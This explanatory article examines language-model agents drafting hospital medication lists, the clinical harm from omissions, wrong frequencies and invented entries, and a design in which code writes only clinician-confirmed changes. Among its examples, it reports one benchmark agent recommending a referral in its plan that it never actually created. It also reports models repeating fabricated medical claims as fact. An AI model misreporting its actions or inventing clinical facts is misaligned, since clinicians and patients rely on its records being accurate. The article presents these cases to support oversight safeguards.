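# Language model agents in medication reconciliation: safety risks and the case for deterministic write paths

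## What medication reconciliation is and where language models enter it

Medication reconciliation means compiling a list of the medicines a patient takes, comparing that list with other lists or orders, and resolving the differences. Hospitals do it mostly at admission, transfer between wards, and discharge. Pharmacists, doctors and nurses usually do it by hand, from sources that disagree. Developers now propose to give part of the work to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language. In the usual proposal, the model drafts the list from the patient's health record and a clinician checks it.

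Medication reconciliation is less clerical than it sounds, and this affects how much of it a language model could safely do.

### One admission, three tasks

*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026), like an earlier review, divides medication reconciliation into building the best possible medication history, finding discrepancies, and resolving them. In an invented case that illustrates these tasks, a 77-year-old woman comes into hospital at night with pneumonia. The emergency doctor glances at her family doctor's medication list, asks a few questions and writes the orders for the ward.

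The next morning, a pharmacist builds the best possible medication history, which is the most complete list of what the patient takes, drawn from more than one source. The family doctor's list has metoprolol and ramipril for blood pressure, atorvastatin for cholesterol, apixaban to prevent clots and levothyroxine for the thyroid. The pharmacy's records show regular collections of everything except ramipril, which the patient last picked up eight months ago. A discharge letter from an earlier stay shows that the hospital stopped ramipril when her kidney function fell, but nobody changed the family doctor's list. The patient confirms this and says she also takes ibuprofen for a bad knee. She buys it without a prescription, so none of the documents list it. The history therefore has five medicines: metoprolol, atorvastatin, apixaban, levothyroxine and ibuprofen.

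The pharmacist then compares the history with the ward orders, which are for metoprolol, atorvastatin and ramipril. Every difference is a discrepancy. Ramipril is only in the orders, while apixaban, levothyroxine and ibuprofen are only in the history.

Resolving the discrepancies means finding out why they occurred. The doctor explains that she held back apixaban because the patient may need a chest drain, and that she would not give ibuprofen to someone with weak kidneys anyway. These discrepancies are intended, so they need a note in the record rather than a correction. She overlooked levothyroxine and copied ramipril from the outdated list. Those discrepancies are unintended, so she changes the orders.

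The two lists don't show that the doctor withheld the apixaban deliberately but forgot the levothyroxine. Only she knows the reason unless she wrote it down, and doctors often don't. *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation* (Kovačević, Nedinić et al., 2025) reports 155 discrepancies among 65 patients at a hospital in Banja Luka. When pharmacists asked the physicians about them, 43 turned out to be deliberate, clinically sound changes that nobody had documented.

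### How often people get the list wrong

Cornish, Knowles and colleagues (2005), in *Unintended Medication Discrepancies at the Time of Hospital Admission*, studied 151 patients on the general medical wards of a Toronto teaching hospital who took at least four regular prescription medicines. A pharmacist or trained student interviewed each patient or a carer and inspected the pill bottles, or used the pharmacy or a written list if there were no bottles. The team gave ward staff 48 hours to catch their own mistakes, then compared this history with the admission orders and asked the doctors which differences were intentional.

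Eighty-one patients, or 53.6 percent, had at least one unintended discrepancy. There were 140 discrepancies: 65 omissions of a medicine the patient took, 35 wrong doses, 24 wrong frequencies and 16 wrong drugs. Three physicians judged that 86 were unlikely to do harm, 46 could cause moderate discomfort or deterioration, and eight could cause severe harm. Their independent ratings agreed only modestly before discussion (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the severity ratings are less reliable than the count of discrepancies.

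Four of the eight severe cases were orders for a drug the patient was not taking. A patient with a bleeding gut had an order for ramipril because someone relied on wrong information in an earlier volume of the chart; the patient reported not taking it before admission. A stroke patient had an order for propafenone, a heart-rhythm drug, months after stopping it.

More recent figures are no better. *REAMINAS* (vom Hofe, Günther and colleagues, 2026) retrospectively studied 256 patients who passed through a Munich emergency department to its admission ward in 2022 and 2023. Emergency doctors had recorded a median of three medicines per patient, while the ward's pharmacists found a median of five. The doctors' medication histories had at least one unintended discrepancy for 82.8 percent of patients, and 60 percent of the unintended discrepancies were omissions.

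Munich's 82.8 percent and Toronto's 53.6 percent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that discrepancies have become more common. The Munich figure compares two medication histories, while the Toronto figure compares a history with orders. The Munich figure also includes medicines such as ibuprofen that a hospital needs to know about but need not prescribe. When vom Hofe's team left those out and compared the pharmacists' history with what doctors had prescribed, 62.9 percent of patients had a discrepancy. Nobody asked the prescribers what they had intended, so a few of those discrepancies may have been deliberate.

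Of the 215 unresolved prescription discrepancies that the Munich team could trace, 137 (63.7 percent) reappeared in the discharge letter. This was partly because the pharmacists' findings did not reach the treating doctors for part of the study. A discharge letter is one of the sources for the medication history at the next admission, so an error in the letter can be carried into that history.

Pharmacists may find more medicines than physicians because they are more careful, but they also check more sources. In Banja Luka, the physicians relied mainly on talking to the patient and on anaesthetists' reports, and listed 189 medicines for the 65 patients. The pharmacists also checked family doctors' records, earlier documents and the medicines patients had brought with them, and listed 334. Omissions made up 91 percent of the unintentional discrepancies there. Cornish and colleagues timed the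 work for 38 patients and found that chart review, interview and follow-up together took a median of 24 minutes. A language model could plausibly shorten the reading, but it does not replace the interview, which was the only source for ibuprofen in the example above.

### Whether reconciliation helps patients

The evidence that fixing these errors improves patients' health is weak. Cochrane's *What interventions improve the accuracy and continuity of medication lists*, a 2018 systematic review by Redmond, Grimes and colleagues, collected 25 randomised trials with 6,995 participants; pharmacists delivered the intervention in 23. In the 20 trials that the reviewers could pool, patients who had reconciliation were about half as likely to have any discrepancy (risk ratio 0.53, 95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.67). But the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low and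 would not conclude that reconciliation reduces discrepancies.

The evidence of benefit is weaker for patient outcomes than for the medication list itself. The risk ratio for adverse drug events was 1.09, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.30. For preventable adverse drug events it was 0.37, but the interval, from 0.09 to 1.57, was too wide to establish a benefit. Cochrane found moderate-certainty evidence that reconciliation probably makes little or no difference to unplanned readmission. *Medication reconciliation during transitions of care as a patient safety strategy*, a systematic review of 18 studies, reached similar conclusions. It found that most unintentional discrepancies had no clinical significance and that reconciliation probably does not reduce later hospital use unless it is combined with other improvements to the handover.

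A wrong list can still harm patients. Serious errors are a small share of all discrepancies, and trials of this size can easily miss an effect on them. But the same uncertainty about health outcomes would apply to a model that drafted lists exactly as well as a pharmacist, so a claim that it improved patients' health would need separate evidence.

### What the software reads, and what it can change

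Much of the information needed for reconciliation is in electronic health records, which are commonly exchanged using a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a record into small structured documents called resources. A prescription or hospital order is a MedicationRequest, which identifies the drug, often by a code from a vocabulary such as RxNorm. In RxNorm, an American system, a particular strength and form of metoprolol, for example, has one number regardless of how the name is spelled. A MedicationRequest also has a status field, with values such as active, completed, stopped, cancelled and on-hold.

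The status field holds only what somebody last entered, which may not match what the patient takes. In the invented case, ramipril would still be active in the family doctor's system because nobody closed the entry, and ibuprofen would have no MedicationRequest. FHIR has a separate resource, the MedicationStatement, for what a patient reports taking, but someone has to ask the patient and fill it in.

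Record volume is another difficulty. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) uses records from Synthea, a program that simulates patients and creates a new MedicationRequest for every refill. A patient with 25 years of chronic disease can have hundreds of entries for a handful of drugs. Pator also cites earlier work in which one patient's complete record exceeded 800,000 lines, far more than a model could read at once. Software therefore has to select what the model reads, and a medicine left out at that step cannot appear in the draft unless the model retrieves it later.

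A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that works in steps and calls software tools, such as a search of a health record. To call a tool, the model writes a short structured request, for instance for all of a patient's MedicationRequests. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then makes another request or gives its answer.

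An agent's tools determine what it can do to a record. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in a realistic copy of a hospital record system, agents read through FHIR's GET requests, which return data without changing the record. They write through POST requests, which create new medication orders, referrals, appointments or messages to patients. An agent with only the GET tools can propose a change but cannot make one. The deterministic write path starts from that restriction and uses ordinary program code to change the record after a clinician has confirmed each field.

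Language model agents have difficulty even when they only read patient records. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 2,931 real clinical questions that had to be answered from FHIR records, and found that the agents had trouble both retrieving the right resources and reasoning over them. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) reports that its best system answered 77 percent of questions correctly, and describes this as well below what clinical use without human verification would require.

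### Precision and recall

Tests of drafted lists mostly report recall and precision. Recall is the share of the correct medicines that the draft includes, and precision is the share of the draft's entries that are correct. Suppose an agent works from the family doctor's record of the woman with pneumonia and returns metoprolol, atorvastatin, apixaban and ramipril. She takes five medicines and the draft includes three of them, so recall is 3/5, or 60 percent. Three of the draft's four entries are correct, so precision is 3/4, or 75 percent. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.67.

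Omissions lower recall. Precision falls when the list contains an out-of-date entry, such as ramipril, or an invented one, meaning a medicine or detail that no source supports. Both measures weight all medicines equally, so leaving out apixaban lowers recall as much as leaving out a vitamin tablet.

These scores also depend on what the tester counts as the right answer. Pator requires the drug's name to match the record character for character, so "metformin 500mg" is an error if the record has "Metformin 500 MG Oral Tablet". This understates accuracy, but the choice of reference list can overstate it. Pator's list is every medicine whose MedicationRequest has the status active, which is reasonable for simulated patients, who have no medicines at home to check. Under that rule, ramipril in the draft above becomes correct, because the family doctor's record still lists it as active, and ibuprofen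 is no longer counted. The draft's precision is then 100 percent (4/4) and its recall 80 percent (4/5), compared with 75 and 60 percent when it is checked against what the patient actually takes.

### How far automation has got

Tabja Bortesi and colleagues searched five databases for studies that used artificial intelligence for any part of reconciliation, excluding tools that used only hand-written rules. Their search ended on 10 June 2024 and produced 94 studies. They sorted these using an existing model of human information processing, which has four stages that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it.

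| Stage | Corresponding work | In the invented admission | Studies, of 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Building the best possible medication history | Collecting five medicines from four sources | 94 |
| Analysing information | Finding discrepancies | Noticing ramipril on the orders and no levothyroxine | 2 |
| Selecting a decision | Resolving discrepancies | Choosing to cancel ramipril and leave apixaban on hold | 0 |
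| Acting | Updating the record, telling the team | Changing the orders | 0 |

All 94 studies dealt with building the medication history, and 92 of them extracted medicines from text or pictures, including photographs of pills. The other two looked for likely omissions in lists that pharmacies already held. Only two studies also identified discrepancies, and none tried to resolve them. Ninety-three studies only developed a model on existing data. The other tested the usability of a web application that showed patients their list, let them confirm or add medicines, and flagged the differences. Much of this work also predates current language models. Thirty-six studies used conditional random fields, an older statistical method for labelling words, while 25 used transformers, the design behind today's models.

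Writing to the record is part of the acting stage, which is outside the three tasks. This boundary matters for safety because a clinician can still reject a mistaken suggestion before it is written. Once it is in the record, a nurse may give the drug, and the next doctor may assume the entry is correct.

Tabja Bortesi and colleagues concede that the boundaries between the earlier stages are less firm than the table suggests. Sources conflict, and whoever builds the history has to choose between them. If a model leaves ramipril off the draft because of the old discharge letter, that is already a decision, even if the model's makers describe it as only gathering information. According to the review, nobody had automated the resolution of discrepancies because a model would need examples labelled with what the clinician intended, and real records seldom contain those labels.

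Extraction, at least, now works well. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026) combined fixed rules with language models to turn 300,720 discharge summaries into tables. Three physicians checked samples against the originals and found 99.3 percent of the items under admission medicines and 97.2 percent of those under discharge medicines correct. These figures measure whether the tables match the summaries. If a summary repeats an error from admission, as many did in Munich, an accurate table repeats it too.

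Since mid-2024, agents in tests have begun making decisions and acting on them. Those in *PhysicianBench* can create medication orders, and MIRA, an agent that Nature Asia described in 2026, makes treatment plans and prescribes inside an isolated record system. Prescribing for a test case differs from reconciling two lists, and in both settings a wrong order reaches no patient. Current hospital use is harder to establish. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues warn that some commercial reconciliation systems may use artificial intelligence without any published evaluation, and a search of the research literature would not find those systems.

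## How a medication list drafted by a model can harm a patient

A mistake in a draft medication list can harm the patient only once a doctor orders from the list or a program checks a new prescription against it. Before then, a reader can question an extra drug, but a missing one is harder to catch because nothing on the list shows that it was left out.

A second hypothetical patient is a 78-year-old woman who takes ten medicines: apixaban, methotrexate, folic acid, bisoprolol, amlodipine, atorvastatin, levothyroxine, vitamin D, paracetamol and latanoprost eye drops. She takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, and 15 mg of methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. Three months ago, a hospital clinic switched her to apixaban from warfarin, an older anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots), and wrote to her family doctor.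 The doctor's practice filed the letter but left the warfarin prescription active. She now comes into hospital with a urinary infection, and an agent drafts her medication list.

### Apixaban goes missing

The simplest reason a model might omit apixaban is that it never received any record of the drug. Suppose the agent retrieves every active prescription from the family doctor's system. The clinic prescribes the apixaban from its own system, so the family doctor's record mentions it only in a sentence in the letter. An agent that does not open the letter will leave apixaban off the list.

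Models also lose details from their input. Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, tested a system that extracts facts from conversations with patients and then compares them with the health record. They measured a 13.6 percent "error cascade" between the two steps and traced it to clinical details lost during extraction, not to mistakes in the comparison.

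A heavy workload may make such losses more common. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave a single agent batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. Its accuracy fell from 73.1 percent with five tasks to 16.6 percent with 80. When a coordinating program passed each task to a separate agent, accuracy fell much less, from 90.6 to 65.3 percent. Drafting a medication list differs from completing a batch of unrelated tasks, but it also means finding many small facts at once, such as the dose, route and frequency of each of ten medicines.

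If the ward doctor orders from the incomplete draft, the patient gets no anticoagulant. Apixaban's effect wears off within a couple of days, and a clot from the heart could then reach her brain and cause a stroke. The risk is small over a short stay, but it grows if the discharge letter repeats the omission and nobody restarts the drug.

A careful reader could still infer the error, because a patient with atrial fibrillation usually takes an anticoagulant. But if the draft omits apixaban and keeps warfarin, the list includes an anticoagulant and looks complete, and the ward may restart the warfarin that her clinic stopped.

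Staff may also trust a list over the patient. MDedge describes a patient in a US veterans' residential programme who began to behave unusually after five days because they lacked prednisone, a steroid. The patient realised they needed more, but the nurse said prednisone was not on the medication list. The patient eventually found the active order on their own phone and went to an emergency department. Conventional record software caused the omission, but a nurse using a model's draft with the same omission would have the same reason to refuse.

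### Warfarin stays beside apixaban

Suppose the agent does open the letter. It finds apixaban there and warfarin among the active prescriptions, and lists both. If the ward orders both, the patient takes two anticoagulants and may bleed seriously, such as in the gut or brain.

This error is easier to spot, since both drugs are on the list and hospital software commonly warns about duplicate treatment. A reader who does not know the patient's history could still mistake the pair for a deliberate overlap, because doctors sometimes prescribe both for a few days when switching a patient from apixaban to warfarin.

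The underlying problem is that two sources disagree. A model might list both drugs, only warfarin, or only apixaban, and each version would look equally tidy. Pugh and colleagues point out that general-purpose memory systems for agents edit older facts to match the user's latest statement. Standard retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input, instead treat everything they retrieve as equally authoritative. Taking the latest entry works for this patient if the clinic's letter is the newest document, but fails if the practice's computer reissued the warfarin last week.

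A correct medication list can still hide something a clinician needs to know. A draft that lists only apixaban is correct, but the family doctor's system still has an active warfarin prescription, so the patient could be given more warfarin after she goes home. Somebody has to close that entry, and nobody will know to do it unless the draft shows the conflict. A draft can also hide a patient's report that they stopped a medicine. Pugh and colleagues argue that such a report should trigger a clinical evaluation, not a silent database update.

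### Methotrexate becomes daily

A patient's methotrexate prescription reads "six 2.5 mg tablets once a week". In FHIR, software can store the timing as separate values for frequency (1), period (1) and unit (week). If a program passes on the frequency and period but drops the unit, the model is left to supply it. Most long-term medicines are taken daily, so the model could plausibly write "15 mg once daily". A model could make the same error when shortening free text.

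The change raises her weekly dose sevenfold, from 15 mg to 105 mg. According to PSQH's *Call to Action*, accidental daily dosing has caused mouth sores, liver and kidney failure, severe bone marrow suppression, bleeding in the gut and, in some cases, death. *Harm and death associated with methotrexate errors* reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, studied four years of methotrexate errors and counted 25 deaths and 48 other serious outcomes, many of them from daily dosing. The margin for error is narrow even at the right frequency. The same article describes two patients who died while taking no more than 20 mg a week, because of other risk factors, including drug interactions.

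Of the three errors, this one is the hardest to find by comparing lists of drug names. The drug and the 15 mg dose are right, and the line looks like the others. A test that matches only names would count the entry as correct, so neither recall nor precision would fall. A pharmacist would probably question "methotrexate daily", but a doctor or nurse who rarely handles the drug might not. NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards, describes a wrong-frequency error that was discovered only after three weeks, when the patient asked for a refill and a pharmacist counselled them. The patient needed a long hospital stay and leucovorin, a rescue drug.

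Errors of dose and route also vary in how easy they are to catch. If a model changed 75 micrograms of levothyroxine to 75 milligrams, a simple dose limit in the ordering software could block the error. But apixaban comes in tablets of 2.5 mg and 5 mg, and both are ordinary doses, so nobody could tell from the list alone that the model had halved the patient's dose. A wrong route can also look normal, because some drugs, such as methotrexate, come both as tablets and as an injection.

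### Entries that belong to nobody, or to somebody else

An invented entry may come from a pattern the model learned in training. For example, doctors commonly prescribe folic acid with methotrexate, so a model might add folic acid to the list of a methotrexate patient who doesn't take it. The patient could then receive a medicine she doesn't need. An invented entry for insulin or an anticoagulant would be far more dangerous than one for a vitamin.

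Software can catch some of these entries by looking for their source. *CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking discharge summaries, separates statements that contradict the record from statements that have no support in it. If a summary gives aspirin as 325 mg and the record has 81 mg, the record contradicts the summary. If a summary mentions an operation that never happened, nothing in the record contradicts it, so a checker can only flag the lack of evidence. That flag is ambiguous for medicines. The constructed patient buys her paracetamol without a prescription, so a program searching her record could not tell it from an invented entry.

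*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. A summary by an AI tool called Annie instead recorded chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and listed a series of medicines with doses and instructions. It attributed the source document to a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A member of staff noticed the mistake and began correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The man was later invited to diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false diagnosis. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the next day, and he came to no reported physical harm. A doctor speaking for the NHS called the case a one-off human error, but another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" if the system produces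 completely inaccurate summaries.

An agent can put another patient's medicines on a list if it searches by name and finds the wrong person, or if a clerk has filed someone else's letter in the chart. The entry then cites a real letter, so a reviewer who checks only the drug and dose against it will find that they match. The reviewer can catch the error only by also comparing the name, date of birth or patient number. A misfiled letter can also harm the patient it belongs to, whose own list may be missing the medicine.

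### Why a list is riskier than advice

If a chatbot tells a doctor that a patient on apixaban should avoid a particular painkiller, the doctor can weigh that advice, and the conversation usually ends there. An accepted medication list, however, stays in the patient's record, where other people and programs treat its entries as facts.

Interaction checks, for example, compare each order a doctor enters with the patient's recorded medicines and allergies. If methotrexate were missing from the constructed patient's list, the software could not warn a doctor who ordered trimethoprim, a common antibiotic for urinary infections, that it can worsen methotrexate's damage to the bone marrow. A false warfarin entry would produce warnings about a drug she no longer takes, and staff who see many such warnings may start to ignore them.

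The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) describes a large-scale case of this failure in *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (VA OIG, 2024). When a hospital on the department's new record system prescribed a drug, the system sent the drug's identification number to a shared database. Hospitals on the old system used those numbers to check for interactions, duplicates and allergies. A coding error corrupted the numbers for prescriptions that went through the mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80 percent of the department's outpatient prescriptions. Staff discovered the error in March 2023, but the database held wrong numbers dating back to October 2020. The supplier had originally tested whether the data was transmitted, but not whether it was accurate once it reached users at the other hospitals.

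Orders and discharge letters copy errors more directly, as the letters in Munich did. If "methotrexate 15 mg daily" reached a discharge letter, the family doctor might update the repeat prescription to match. At the next admission, an agent would find the same wrong frequency in both documents and might count them as independent confirmation, although one was copied from the other.

Models that use the list later can compound the error too. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated language models as medication safety reviewers. Given a list without apixaban, such a reviewer might sensibly recommend an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation. If the family doctor prescribed one and the patient still had apixaban at home, the patient could take both. The original omission would be hard to suspect because the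 recommendation follows correctly from the list. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), a survey that ranks medical systems by how much they may do, makes the general point that each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below. Extracting a medication list is near the bottom of its scale, and drafting orders for approval is at the top.

Later models often don't question doubtful entries. Medical Brief reports that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 20 language models false claims, some of them inserted into real hospital notes. According to Pye (2026), in *AI models can spread false medical advice as fact*, models regularly passed on fabricated statements as fact when they were written in medical language. A false entry in an accepted medication list would look clinical in the same way.

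### How a small error rate affects many lists

A model with a recall of 95 percent misses one medicine in 20 on average, and a longer list gives it more chances to miss one. If the draft includes each medicine independently with probability r, the probability that it includes all n of a patient's medicines is rⁿ, and the probability of at least one omission is 1 − rⁿ. For the constructed patient, who takes ten medicines, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

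| Recall per medicine | 5 medicines | 10 medicines | 15 medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% | 54% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 14% |

To keep the chance of an omission from a ten-item list below 5 percent, recall would have to be about 99.5 percent.

The formula assumes that every medicine is equally likely to be included and that omissions are independent. Real omissions probably cluster. For example, an agent that fails to open a clinic letter misses every medicine that only the letter mentions. At the same average recall, clustering puts more omissions on fewer lists. If the model missed all ten medicines for 5 percent of patients and none for the rest, only 5 percent of lists would have an omission. If it never missed more than one medicine per patient, 50 percent would. The 40 percent figure is therefore an estimate within a wide range, and finding the actual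 figure requires counting complete lists.

Neither recall nor the formula measures harm. The formula also leaves out wrong doses and invented entries, and counting them would raise the share of lists with an error.

### People make these mistakes too

All three errors in the constructed case can happen without a language model. Doctors in Toronto ordered drugs that patients had stopped, and ISMP published its count of methotrexate deaths in 2004. Older software also loses medicines. VA OIG's *Medication Management Deficiencies after the New Electronic Health Record Go-Live* (2022) found that medicines disappeared from lists at a veterans' hospital in Spokane after staff had reconciled them. Staff then entered the lists by hand, which could introduce more errors.

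So an omission in a model's draft doesn't show that the patient would have been safer without the model. A model that really included 95 percent of what patients take would do much better than the emergency doctors in Munich, even if 40 percent of its ten-item lists were incomplete. It would compare much less favourably with a pharmacist who has time to interview the patient. The comparison also depends on the task. *CuraView* cites a study in which discharge summaries written by language models averaged 2.91 errors, and those written by physicians averaged 1.82.

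A human check helps most when the person and the model make different mistakes. If the pharmacist checks the draft only against the family doctor's record, the outdated warfarin prescription will mislead both the pharmacist and the model. A call to the patient or her pharmacy could expose the error because it adds a source that the model didn't have.

A model's errors can be harder to notice than a person's. When a hurried doctor writes "blood pressure tablet, ?name", the next reader can see that the name needs checking. A model can fill the same gap with a drug, a dose and a frequency, in the same wording as the entries it copied correctly. A model's fabrications can also be more elaborate. A tired clerk might record the wrong diagnosis for a patient, but would be unlikely to add matching prescriptions and a hospital that doesn't exist. Fluent, complete entries may also encourage automation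 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

The other difference is scale. A pharmacist who misreads one weekly prescription endangers one patient, but a drafting tool that drops the word "week" from a common way of writing directions can repeat the error for every patient whose record has that wording, at every hospital that uses the tool. Ordinary code can also repeat an error across many patients, as the corrupted drug numbers showed, so the program that writes a confirmed list needs testing too. One repair can stop the fault everywhere, but it doesn't correct errors already in the record. The supplier fixed the veterans' software within about a week of the discovery, but VA OIG reported that the data of about 120,000 patients were still wrong more than six months later.

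## How a deterministic write path works, and the arguments for and against it

In a deterministic write path, a language model reads the record and suggests what the medication list should contain, a clinician decides on each suggestion, and ordinary program code makes the approved changes. Only the code is deterministic, meaning that it does the same thing every time it gets the same input. The model can still make mistakes, so the aim is to give the clinician a chance to reject them before they reach the record. The steps below combine parts of several published proposals with safeguards that FHIR already has.

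### Reading without permission to write

HL7, which maintains the FHIR standard, leaves authentication, authorisation and audit to security guidance separate from FHIR's rules for exchanging resources. A companion specification, *SMART App Launch*, lets an application request permissions, known as scopes, to read or change records. A scope specifies a type of resource and the allowed operations: c for create, r for read, u for update, d for delete and s for search. For example, patient/MedicationRequest.rs lets an application read and search one patient's prescriptions and orders, while patient/MedicationRequest.cruds also lets it add, change and delete them.

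In the read-only phase, the agent's tools have only .rs scopes, limited to the resources they need, such as prescriptions, pharmacy supplies, allergies and letters. A separate program holds the write credentials, and the agent never receives them.

HL7 advises applications to request only the scopes they need, but the server may grant different ones. In one of HL7's examples, an application asks for access to a patient's allergies and receives permission to read and write everything about that patient. The program that starts the agent should therefore check the granted scopes and stop if they include c, u or d (create, update or delete).

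When the agent reads the record, the server also applies the permissions of the user who opened the application. It can report a search as successful while leaving out results that this user isn't allowed to see, so the agent would work from an incomplete record without getting an error message.

### A proposal that code can check

The model returns a structured proposal in which each line has an action (keep, add, change, stop or unresolved), a medicine, a dose, a route, a frequency and a source. Pugh and colleagues made sources easy to cite by giving their model a summary of the record with a code beside each item. For reconciliation, each line should cite the identifier and version of the entry it came from, because a record can have several entries for one drug with different doses and dates, and a drug code alone would not distinguish them.

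Code then checks every line before a clinician sees it. It confirms that the drug code exists, that the source belongs to the right patient, that the dose is within set limits, and that no other line contains a drug of the same class. If the source is a letter, the code compares the patient's name and date of birth in the letter with those in the record.

Matching a drug's name to its code can go wrong when there are several near matches. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a prototype that advises pharmacy customers on emergency contraception. When a customer's words resembled several entries in a table of allergies, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model might take the first, choose none, or reuse the customer's wording. The developers added a tool that returns the closest matches, so that the agent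 can ask the customer which one is right. A reconciliation program could treat "metoprolol" similarly, since the drug comes as two salts with different dosing schedules, by showing both and leaving the line unresolved.

The check for omissions compares the proposal with everything the agent retrieved. Let S be the set of source entries and c(p) the entries that line p cites. The code requires that

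- c(p) is not empty for any line p, so every line has a source;
- the union of c(p) over all lines equals S, so every source entry appears somewhere in the proposal.

An invented entry fails the first condition unless the model also attaches a false citation, and a dropped entry fails the second. The model can still propose to stop an old prescription, but it has to list and cite it. The second condition matters because the models in Pator's tests missed active medicines more often than they invented them.

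A line can cite the right entry and still misstate it, so the code also compares the drug, dose, route and frequency with those in the source. A safer design has the model return only an action and an entry's identifier, and the code copies the other fields. The model then cannot change a weekly dose to a daily one. This design works only if the source is structured.

### Confirmation and the write

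The clinician sees the proposed list beside the current one, with the sources, and accepts, edits or rejects each line. Lines marked "keep" need a decision too, because an outdated prescription may be among them. If the software ticks them in advance, the clinician can confirm the whole list without reading it.

The screen must also show the values that the code will write. A FHIR prescription can hold its directions twice, as a sentence for people and as separate values for software. If the screen showed the model's sentence, "once a week", but the separate values described a daily dose, the clinician would confirm a weekly dose and the code would write a daily one. The code can prevent this by generating the sentence from the values.

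*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a framework for controlling what clinical agents do, ties each authorisation to a hash of the action. A hash is a short string that software calculates from data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different string. A reconciliation program can calculate a hash when the clinician confirms a line and again just before the write, and stop if the two hashes differ. The program builds the FHIR resource from the confirmed fields and never from the model's text.

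The record may have changed while the clinician was reading. FHIR servers can give each version of a resource its own identifier. To update an entry, a program sends an If-Match header containing the identifier of the version it read, and the server rejects the update if the current version is different. The NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API* requires this header for every update. The NHS documentation gives 409 as the error code for a mismatch, while Microsoft's *REST API capabilities in the FHIR service in Azure Health Data Services* gives 412, so the writing program has to recognise both.

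If-Match protects only the entry that the program is updating. If a doctor prescribes a new anticoagulant while the pharmacist reviews the draft, the existing entries keep their version numbers and If-Match does not detect the addition. The program should repeat its searches just before writing and return the list to the pharmacist if any entry has been added, changed or removed. It can also send related changes as a FHIR transaction, which the server either completes in full or rejects. Without a transaction, a failure partway through could add apixaban and leave warfarin active.

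A different problem arises when the server stores a new entry but its reply never reaches the program, because a simple retry could then create a second copy. Oracle's *Conditional Create* describes a method in which the program sends a search along with the new entry, and the server creates the entry only if the search finds no match. This makes the write idempotent, meaning that repeating it does not create a second copy. In *Request Idempotency* (2020), a discussion among FHIR developers, Lloyd McKenzie suggested this method to someone who wanted to handle repeated requests.

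A search for the drug's name could match an old prescription, and the server would then ignore the new one. The program should instead give each confirmed line its own identifier, search for that identifier, and reuse it for every retry. According to the documentation of Medplum, a supplier of health record software, the program needs permission to search as well as create.

A success code does not prove that the server created anything. If one existing entry matches, the server ignores the new entry and returns "200 OK", according to the rule quoted in a change request in HL7's issue tracker. If a program retries an update that has already succeeded, the retry fails because the version in its If-Match header is out of date. The program then has to read the entry to find out whether its own earlier attempt or somebody else's edit changed the version.

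After each write, the code must read the stored entry back, even when nothing fails, and should compare it with the confirmed entry field by field. NHS guidance on appointment booking warns that a receiving system may merge new content with old, alter it under its own rules, or not support every field. The model's own account of what it did cannot replace this check. In *PhysicianBench*, one agent recommended an urgent cardiology referral in its written plan but never created the referral in the record.

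The program then logs the proposal, the clinician's edits, the fields it sent and the stored result. FHIR has two resources for this: Provenance, which records who produced an entry and from what, and AuditEvent, which records that an action occurred. When auditing is on, Firely's server creates both each time a program updates an entry. In ClinGuard, each log entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an entry later breaks the chain of hashes. Wu and colleagues concede that someone with enough access could replace both the log and the tools that verify it, and they recommend regularly storing the latest hash with an outside party.

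A hospital may be unable to build the final step, in which software writes the confirmed list to the record. Wu and colleagues report that record vendors broadly support reading through SMART but tightly restrict writing. If staff have to copy the list by hand, they can introduce new errors, as the staff in Spokane could.

### The three errors of the constructed patient

The previous section described a 78-year-old woman with a urinary infection. Suppose her family doctor's system has nine active entries, for warfarin and for all her medicines except apixaban and paracetamol. If the agent opens the letter but makes two of the errors described earlier, part of its proposal might look like this.

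| Proposed line | Source it cites | Result of the code's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep levothyroxine 75 micrograms once daily | Family doctor's entry | Goes to the clinician |
| Keep warfarin | Family doctor's entry | Blocked: two anticoagulants |
| Add apixaban 5 mg twice daily | Clinic's letter | Blocked: two anticoagulants |
| Keep methotrexate 15 mg once daily | Family doctor's entry | Blocked: the source has a weekly dose |

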